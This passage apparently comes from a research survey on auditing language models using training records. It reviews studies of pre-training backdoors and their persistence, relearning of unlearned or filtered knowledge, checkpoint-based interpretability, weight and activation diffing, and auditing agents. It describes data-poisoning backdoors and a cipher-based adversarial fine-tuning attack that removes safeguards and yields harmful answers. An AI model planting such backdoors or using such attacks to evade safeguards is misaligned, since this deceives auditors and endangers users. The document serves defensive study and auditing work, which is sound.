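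These experiments measured the backdoor at the end of pre-training, so they don't show whether it would survive post-training. To study the effect of further training, Souly and colleagues used Pythia's public checkpoints and optimiser states. They resumed training from about a quarter of the way through, halfway through and near the end, adding the same poisoned batches each time. At a fixed learning rate, the model learned the German backdoor after about four batches in all three cases. When the researchers continued pre-training on clean data, the backdoor weakened slowly.

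The backdoor faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples with clean ones. All three mixtures initially produced a success rate close to 100%. One rate then fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The training record therefore contained a difference that an immediate test with the trigger would have missed. But nobody knows how to use that difference to predict how a backdoor will fade, and Souly and colleagues decline to draw a rule from three cases.

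Timing made a clearer difference in fine-tuning. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The clean examples in between must have made the backdoor harder to learn, though the researchers can't explain why. Clean data also weakened backdoors that the model had already learned, and after 100,000 clean examples their success rate was close to zero. When the learning rate shrank during the run, even larger numbers of poisoned examples had little effect at the end. We therefore also need to know the learning-rate schedule to interpret the timing of poisoned data.

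Souly and colleagues described the evidence as inconclusive on whether pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training. More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. They survived more often in larger models and did not show up in tests on ordinary inputs.

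### Reversion towards pre-training

If fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, we might expect backdoors from pre-training to be especially persistent. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that there is such a tendency and call it *elasticity*. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, the theory predicts that its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

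$$\Delta_i \propto \frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much the model's fit to dataset $i$ worsens, and $|D_i|$ is the amount of data in that dataset. If the pre-training dataset is 1,000 times as large as the safety dataset, the model's fit to the safety data worsens about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

To test the prediction, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desirable behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models with more training on the desirable behaviour started with better scores but lost them faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in checkpoints with more pre-training (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). These checkpoints came from one model's pre-training, so they differed in more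 than the amount of data. Ji and colleagues list the theory's dependence on an assumption about how the data are distributed as its main limitation.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, and the theory doesn't easily extend to them. If we applied the formula to a backdoor learned from only 250 documents, we would expect further training to erase it almost immediately. But Souly and colleagues saw the German backdoor fade slowly under clean pre-training. This may be because, as in the toy model, training without the trigger provides little gradient against the triggered behaviour, however little data the model learned it from.

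The amount of pre-training data also leaves a lot unexplained. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual fine-tuning examples and finds that those with high gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the answers it is supposed to learn, contribute most to reversion. A buyer can test whether a particular dataset will weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning a copy and asking it harmful questions, which doesn't require a secret trigger.

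### Training a copy without knowing the trigger

A buyer who knows the trigger can test a backdoor in the same way, by fine-tuning a copy of the model and checking whether the trigger still works. The training record then adds no information about the result. The researchers in all these backdoor experiments could measure persistence because they had chosen the triggers themselves.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can fine-tune a copy of the model but can't measure $S(W, D)$. Ordinary tests won't help much. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models with the gibberish backdoor were indistinguishable from clean ones on prompts without the trigger. Inspecting the weights may not reveal the trigger either.

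The training record can help the buyer find the trigger. If the record includes the poisoned documents and the buyer recognises them, the buyer can try the trigger on a copy of the model and no longer needs the record to find out whether the backdoor survived. Recognising the documents may be difficult because they can be a tiny share of the training data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, only about one training token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document.

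A record that doesn't reveal the trigger can still change the probability that a model has a backdoor, as in the earlier supplier example. After passing a test, the contractor's models had a 17.4% chance of having one, and models trained in-house had a 1.9% chance. Let $q$ be the probability that a planted backdoor survives the buyer's fine-tuning. The chance that a backdoor remains in the contractor's model is $0.174q$, which is 15.7% if $q$ is 0.9 and 1.7% if $q$ is 0.1. A model trained in-house would also have a 1.7% chance if $q$ were 0.9, so the buyer's estimate depends as much on $q$ as on who trained the model.

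Published experiments give the buyer little basis for choosing $q$. In the Llama replication, the same kind of fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but left it in two others, although the backdoor's success rate had started at 100% in all three. A record of the optimiser and the data used to plant the backdoor would have distinguished these models, but one example of each is too few to reliably predict what would happen in a new model. For now, a training record is more useful for judging whether someone planted a backdoor than for predicting whether it will survive.

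Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers include harmless backdoors in large pre-training runs to study which ones work and persist. If the developer disclosed the trigger for one, a buyer could fine-tune a copy of the model and check whether the backdoor still worked. If it did, the buyer would know that this fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove backdoors from pre-training. If it didn't, a malicious backdoor might still have survived, because backdoors differ so much in persistence. The buyer could also plant a test backdoor by fine-tuning, without the developer's help, but it might not last as long as one learned in pre-training.

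## How easily removed knowledge is relearned

An auditor can test for removed knowledge without knowing a secret trigger. If a developer has removed virology from a model, the auditor can ask it virology questions, then fine-tune a copy on the subject and see how quickly it learns to answer them. Filtered and unlearned models may both fail the questions at first, but they often learn the answers at very different speeds.

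Suppose a model answers question $i$ with the number $g \cdot k_i$, where $k_i$ is the value it has stored for that question and $g$ is a gate shared by all the questions. The correct answers to two questions are 3 and 5. One developer left both answers out of the training data, so the stored values are both 0, and the gate is open ($g = 1$). Another developer trained on both answers and then closed the gate, so the stored values are 3 and 5, but $g = 0$. Both models answer 0 to both questions.

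Both models now take one training step on the first question only, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Gate $g$ | Stored values | Answers before | Answers after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| Suppressed | 0 | 3, 5 | 0, 0 | 2.7, 4.5 |

In the suppressed model, the gradient for the gate is $(0 - 3) \cdot 3 = -9$, so a single step opens it to 0.9. This also brings back most of the second answer, although nobody trained the model on the second question. In the filtered model, the step raises the first stored value from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the second at 0, because neither the model's weights nor its new training data contain anything about the second answer.

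### How researchers measure relearning

Most studies count the steps or tokens of further training that a model needs to reach a baseline:

$$R(W) = \min\{\, n : L(T_n(W)) \le L_{\text{ref}} \,\}$$

$T_n(W)$ is the model after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens about the removed subject, and $L$ is its loss on other text about that subject. $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model, usually one trained on all the data. A higher $R$ means slower relearning.

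A high $R$ can have causes unrelated to the removed subject. Crude unlearning can damage a model so badly that it learns everything slowly, so researchers also compare the models' losses on other subjects. A poorly chosen learning rate can make any model look resistant to relearning, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, gave each model the learning rate that brought it to the baseline in the fewest steps. The choice of optimiser can also affect relearning speed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that models pre-trained with the Muon optimiser relearned more slowly when fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam, than with Muon.

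Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that if a model recovers removed knowledge after, say, 50 steps of fine-tuning, that number alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. More recent studies therefore apply the same fine-tuning to a model whose training data was filtered to exclude the subject. This shows how long the model takes to learn the subject when it starts with little or no knowledge of it.

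### Filtering compared with unlearning

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained language models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to produce models that knew no biology. In one version, they trained on all the articles and then applied *RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common form of approximate unlearning. RMU trains the model to produce meaningless internal signals when it reads about the unwanted subject:

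$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the signals at a chosen layer. The first term pushes the signals for unwanted text, $x_f$, towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second term keeps the signals for other text, $x_r$, close to those of the original model, $h_0$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Shilov and colleagues used RMU to change parts of only three of the model's 16 layers, so much of what the model had learned about biology was probably still in the other layers.

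Two other versions trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A fourth version used the paper's own method, *SGTM* (selective gradient masking), which lets biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights, then sets those weights to zero when training ends.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

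| Version | Steps to baseline | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed about two-thirds of that amount, which suggests they were learning much of the subject for the first time. The RMU model needed about a tenth as much.

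The SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models at general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched it on general knowledge. SGTM still needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially hidden. Even so, a model that had trained on biology articles was about as hard to retrain as one that had never seen them.

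Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering at several model sizes, up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered in three ways: removing whole medical documents, keeping medical words in the text without training the model to predict them, or replacing those words with a marker. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text as the RMU model to reach the baseline. The model not trained to predict medical words needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the model trained with markers needed 13 times as many.

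Before this fine-tuning, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, so a test would have suggested that it knew the least medicine. Its loss dropped almost immediately once fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

These results also show that "never learned" is a matter of degree. On medical text, the largest document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When markers replaced medical words in the training data, the equivalent unfiltered model used less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering leaves some medicine in the data because filters miss some documents and many documents on other subjects contain a little medicine. If a training record contains only the description "filtered for medicine", it could refer to either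 model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They measured harmless biological knowledge as a proxy for knowledge useful in making a biological weapon. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the rest, so the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the ordinary one.

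The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. The safeguards were versions of *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful text. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A model that relearns slowly may therefore still help someone who already has the right documents.

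### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

In the toy model, training on one question brought back the answer to another. Deeb and Roger used this effect to test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They first defined removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the true answer and $U(W)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

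$$I(U(W);Y) = 0$$

The condition is that the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, if the organisation had been founded in the other year. Filtering meets this condition if the filter catches every mention of the founding year and nothing else in the data reveals it.

Deeb and Roger estimated how much information about unlearned facts remained in a model's weights. They used an indirect test because nobody can rerun history with a different fact, such as another founding year. They took sets of facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. If the model got these right, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

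They compared the unlearned model's accuracy with that of the original model after the same fine-tuning, because practice with the question format might help any model. In tests on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pre-training. This was true of all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, at settings that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

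They also tried the test on invented birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning works better on facts learned this way than on facts learned in pre-training. A researcher who tests an unlearning method on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it would work on knowledge from pre-training. To interpret such a test, we need to know whether the model learned the facts in pre-training or in fine-tuning.

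### Relearning from harmless data

Removed knowledge can also return when someone fine-tunes a model on text that looks harmless, which researchers call *benign relearning*. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after being fine-tuned on general descriptions of the characters. A company that adapts an unlearned model for its own purposes could accidentally restore the missing knowledge this way.

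The topic of the fine-tuning text appears to affect relearning much less than early results suggested. In BLUR, a benchmark from 2025, the texts closest in topic to the removed material brought back the most, which seemed to support the idea that models relearn because related text helps them recall what was removed. But Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. When they repeated the comparison with equal numbers of updates and scored each model at its best step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

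Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the fine-tuning sentences matters more for relearning than their topic. They took a Llama model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors and made it unlearn everything about ten of them. They then tried to bring back those ten authors' names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. One set contained questions about other facts, such as where the ten authors were born, but none about their names. The other contained questions about other authors' names, in the same wording as the removed questions.

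They measured how similar two sentences are in form by counting $d$, the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one change, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the removed questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same ten authors.

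Fine-tuning on the questions with the same wording recovered more names under all three unlearning methods. One method, *gradient ascent*, moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the unwanted text. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, but a few updates on the questions about other authors' names recovered some of the missing names.

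To explain this, Yoon and colleagues looked at different parts of the answers and found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase ("The full name of the author is...") more than the name itself. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrase, and the name returned with it. In the toy model, the phrase would correspond to the gate. Suppose a third, harmless question uses the same gate, and its stored value and correct answer are both 2. One training step on this question opens the suppressed model's gate from 0 to 0.4, which raises its answers to the two removed questions from 0 to 1.2 and 2. The same step changes nothing in the filtered model, because that model already answers the harmless question correctly.

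This explanation also led to a remedy, which was to rephrase the removed questions in many different ways before unlearning them, so that the unlearning had to act on the names. After 50 steps of this unlearning, none of the names came back, and the model also retained more about the authors it was supposed to keep.

The experiment probably exaggerates the role of wording, because its questions and answers follow unusually rigid templates. The evidence from BLUR is weaker, because the three sets of fine-tuning text in the Harry Potter test were about equally similar to the removed material (0.177 to 0.189), which makes it hard to establish much about wording. The model had also learned about the fictitious authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that knowledge from pre-training may behave differently.

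### Suppression during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi found a training history that produces slower relearning than only filtering the subject out of the training data. If learning a subject leaves traces that speed up relearning, we might instead expect a model that never learned it to be the hardest to retrain.

The researchers pre-trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web text, after removing the fifth of the text that a classifier rated most medical. This filter caught about 99% of medical documents, though more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. For the DETER models, they also used some of the removed documents as negative examples, taking one step of gradient ascent on strongly medical documents after every 50 ordinary updates.

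The researchers then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until its loss on other PubMed articles matched an unfiltered model's. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. "Token filtering" is Rathi and Radford's method of replacing medical words with markers.

| Weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
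|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pre-training made relearning 3 times slower than filtering alone in the smallest model and 20 times slower in the largest. General damage doesn't explain the difference, because the DETER models' loss on ordinary web text was at most 0.04 higher than the unfiltered model's. But they got noticeably worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

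When Glarou and Jaggi used gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge during pre-training, relearning took 13.5 times as long as with filtering alone. When they instead applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-weight model, using the same medical documents, relearning took only about 5% longer than with filtering alone. They don't know why the timing matters so much. The models suppressed during pre-training might contain less medical knowledge, or they might organise their knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to add.

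RMU did slightly better than filtering here, but worse in the two earlier comparisons. The results are compatible because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. An auditor who reads "unlearned with RMU" in a training record should therefore expect faster or slower relearning depending on what the model had learned before the unlearning.

The token counts are also far smaller than in the Wikipedia experiment, even for filtering alone. One likely reason is that the unfiltered model, which serves as the baseline, had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so PubMed's technical style was probably fairly new to it as well. Before fine-tuning, the filtered models' loss on PubMed was only slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, by about 0.2 at the two largest sizes. A filtered model could make up that difference partly by getting used to the style.

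Results on medical exam questions support this interpretation. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-weight model's loss was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When the filtered model reached the PubMed baseline, the gap was 1.54. It had relearned medicine by the PubMed measure without getting any better at answering medical questions.

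Even the most resistant model reached the baseline after only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its pre-training. The study trained only one model for each setting, tested medical knowledge rather than anything dangerous, and included no model larger than about a billion weights. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage continues to grow in larger models.

### What predicts how fast a model relearns

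A model's current answers are a poor guide to how easily it will relearn removed knowledge. In the 521-million-weight models, RMU and DETER raised the loss on medical questions by almost the same amount, 5.35 and 5.33, but the DETER model needed ten times as many tokens to reach the PubMed baseline. DETER normally keeps separate optimiser memories for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi used a shared memory in a 113-million-weight model, the suppression looked far more effective before fine-tuning, raising PubMed loss by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but relearning took almost the same number of tokens.

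For a specified fine-tuning procedure with a fresh optimiser, how easily a model relearns removed knowledge depends only on its weights, so an auditor who has them can measure this by training a copy. The test takes little compute compared with pre-training. Even Glarou and Jaggi's longest runs on their two largest models used only 0.08% as many tokens as pre-training.

A training record can still help the auditor set up the test. Nobody can fine-tune a copy on every possible subject, so a list of what the developer filtered or unlearned helps narrow the choice. For Deeb and Roger's test, the auditor needs to know which facts the developer unlearned. A checkpoint from just before the unlearning can serve as the reference model. A filtered model has no such checkpoint, so the developer would have to train a second model without the filter. Knowing the optimiser from the record could also keep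 the auditor from choosing a weak test and overestimating the model's resistance.

The record also gives the auditor some idea of which removed knowledge will return fastest. In all three comparisons of filtering with suppression after ordinary training, the filtered models relearned more slowly, so an auditor with time for only a few tests should probably start with subjects that the developer unlearned. But the record can't replace the test, because the advantage of filtering ranged from 1.5 times to more than 10 times, and the filtered models took anywhere from 100,000 to 92 million tokens to relearn.

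Inferring a model's training history from how fast it relearns is even less reliable than the reverse. A model that relearns biology slowly may never have learned it, it may have been through SGTM or DETER, or its developer may have altered the weights to obstruct fine-tuning, as Rosati and colleagues did. Thudi and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's parameters alone.

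An auditor can sometimes catch a false record, though. Suppose a developer claims that a model never saw a certain set of facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on half of the facts. If the copy then answers questions about the other half correctly, the model must have already learned them, so the claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim may be true, or the developer may have hidden the knowledge too well for this test to uncover.

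## Using the training record to find hidden mechanisms

An auditor who knows what a developer removed from a model can test for it directly. Hidden mechanisms are harder to test for, because the auditor doesn't know what they do or which inputs activate them. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their answers, mostly look for mechanisms in finished models.

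Naomi Saphra argued against this habit in 2023, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. She compares it to biology before Darwin, when Europeans thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was happily feeding a guest. Only the evolutionary history shows that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several explanations usually fit a structure found in a finished network.
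2. The way the structure developed can help to tell these explanations apart.
3. A researcher who studies only the final state can therefore easily settle on a plausible story that is false.

A neuron can respond to a certain kind of word even if the model doesn't use it to process those words. It may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, if the model relied on it early in training and later stopped. It may also be a side effect of training that never had a use. A researcher can switch the neuron off and see whether the model gets worse, but Saphra doesn't think this test is conclusive. Switching off a neuron produces internal signals that never occurred in training, and the model may get worse for that reason alone.

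For example, suppose a model's output is $f(x) + u(x) - v(x)$, where $f$ gives the correct answer and $u$ and $v$ both equal $5x$. Since $u$ and $v$ cancel, the model would work just as well if we removed both. But if we switch off only $u$, the answer for $x = 1$ is wrong by 5, which makes $u$ look essential. If an early checkpoint contains only $u$, and $v$ grows in later checkpoints as $f$ improves, then $u$ is probably a crude strategy that the model later learned to cancel.

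Saphra had a similar problem in her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Some runs were either trapped in the worse cluster or just slower and would have left it eventually. The team looked at several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

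She doesn't claim that observing training is always necessary or sufficient. Causal claims still require experiments, and a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a particular property. She advises repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work when a developer has published them.

### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, applied this approach to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT contains *attention heads*, components that control how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a word. Some heads specialise in grammar. When BERT has to fill in "builds" in "the bird builds nests", one head focuses on the subject, "bird", and another on the object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this pattern *syntactic attention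 structure*.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes conflicting evidence from finished models about whether certain attention heads matter. In 2019, one group observed that these heads' attention matched grammatical relations, and another found that removing them did more damage than removing other heads, which suggested that the model relies on them for grammar. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished models trained with different seeds, they found no significant correlation between how closely attention matched grammatical relations and the models' loss or grammar scores.

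The checkpoints gave a clearer picture. In three training runs, the structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, along with a steep drop in the loss. Scores on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, jumped soon afterwards. To find out whether the structure caused the improvement, the researchers trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

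$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting missing words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, which suppresses the structure, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

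| Syntactic attention structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Promoting the structure made the jump in grammar scores come earlier, and suppressing it prevented the jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that some grammatical abilities depend on the structure, although the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them. More of the structure didn't produce better grammar by the end of training, which may be why the two were uncorrelated across the 25 finished models.

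The experiment doesn't fully separate what a model needs for learning from what it needs when it is used. The penalty on the structure lasted throughout training, so the suppressed models also lacked the structure when they were tested on grammar. The runs with temporary suppression are more informative about learning. After a brief suppression, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly, but after a long one, it never rose abruptly, even though the penalty was gone.

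The training record contributed only part of this evidence. Checkpoints showed that the structure came before the grammatical ability. To show that the structure caused the ability, Chen and colleagues had to train new models. This required the data, code and settings, but no checkpoints from the original run.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) supports Saphra's first premise. The researchers asked whether only one explanation of a network's behavior can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". Their network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for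 explanations.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute the right answer on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 536 valid interpretations each in terms of logical steps. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could be carrying out the steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding units in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

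The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues say that the problem might not arise in large language models, though someone would have to show why. They also question whether it matters, since several explanations may work equally well if we only want to predict or control a model's behaviour. An auditor looking for a hidden mechanism has more reason to care, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour on every tested input can still predict different behaviour on an untested one.

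The study does not support Saphra's second premise. Nobody has shown that checkpoints would reduce the tens of thousands of explanations of the XOR network to one, and each checkpoint might have thousands of explanations of its own.

### What experiments on the final weights can settle

One objection to Saphra's argument is that the weights determine what a model computes now, so experiments on them can settle whether it uses a structure. In the example with $u$ and $v$, switching off both at once leaves every answer unchanged, which proves that the pair does nothing useful. The experiments Saphra criticises mislead because they change too little, or the wrong things.

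The objection is right about present mechanisms. It doesn't apply to whether a model needs certain attention heads to learn grammar, because that question is about how other training runs would turn out. But an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release usually wants to know about its present mechanisms.

A bounded observer's difficulty is choosing which experiment to run. A model with 1,000 parts allows 1,000 experiments that switch off one part, 499,500 that switch off two and about 166 million that switch off three. An auditor who has seen $v$ grow to cancel $u$ during training can test that pair first. The proof still comes from the experiment on the final weights, so a misleading record can't change the result, though it could lead the auditor to try the wrong experiments.

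Checkpoints can also narrow the search for the training data behind a behaviour. Suppose an auditor finds a suspicious response in a finished Pythia model, and the model kept this response once it had learned it. The auditor can test the middle one of the 154 checkpoints, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. At most eight tests will find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the response appeared. These are usually a thousand updates apart, and a thousand updates cover about one million of the run's 146 million training sequences. Because Pythia's data order is public, the auditor can search those sequences first.

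### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The most widely available checkpoint is often the *base model*, from which a developer started fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how much an auditor can learn from it without seeing the fine-tuning data. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between their internal signals:

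$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right)$$

In this formula, $h_j$ stands for the signals in the middle layer at the $j$-th token of text $x_i$, "ft" marks the fine-tuned model, and $N$ is 10,000. The researchers used only the first five tokens of each text. They added a multiple of this average difference to the fine-tuned model's signals while it answered ordinary requests, and its answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. For instance, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model that had learned false facts about baking wrote about a cake-baking method.

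Minder and colleagues gave such results to an *auditing agent*, a language model that investigates another model, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been about. They tested it on 33 models with different kinds of narrow fine-tuning. When the agent could ask each pair of models five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. When it could ask none, it identified 82%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the internal differences identified only 39%. The test had no false-alarm rate, because all 33 models had something to find.

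In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the directions in which the change is strongest (the top *singular vectors* of the difference). They then check how closely the fine-tuned model's internal signals line up with these directions as it runs. In models trained to forget a topic, this detected with up to 95.42% accuracy when the model was processing that topic. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so this figure doesn't give the rate of either. For some well-known released models, the method also revealed what developers had emphasised in fine-tuning, including mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

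Both methods can miss anything the two models share. If an attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the base model may have the backdoor too, and subtracting one model from the other could remove the evidence. The auditor would then need a checkpoint from before the poisoning, and developers rarely release those.

The traces that Minder and colleagues found also depend on narrow fine-tuning. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents no longer reliably identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

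### Auditing with the fine-tuning data

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models on the customers' own data. A malicious customer can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a dataset in which every example looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an auditing agent could catch such customers. They used eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuned models, and audited each one 20 times with every combination of tools. The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers then set the alarm threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarms on the harmless models.

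| What the agent could use | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | Attacks detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
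| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training data helped mainly by suggesting what to test. In one attack, the customer had fine-tuned the model to answer harmful requests written in a secret cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask for bomb-making instructions. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful one in the same cipher. An auditor with only the model would have had to guess the cipher.

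The exact detection rates are uncertain. With 100 audits of harmless models for each combination of tools, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the detection rate with all the tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the combination in the row above still detected 45.3%. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the data help than that any particular set of tools is best. Some of the false alarms were also reasonable, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

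More computation helped even without more information. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each model using the data and questions, then had another agent review their reports and investigate further if necessary. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

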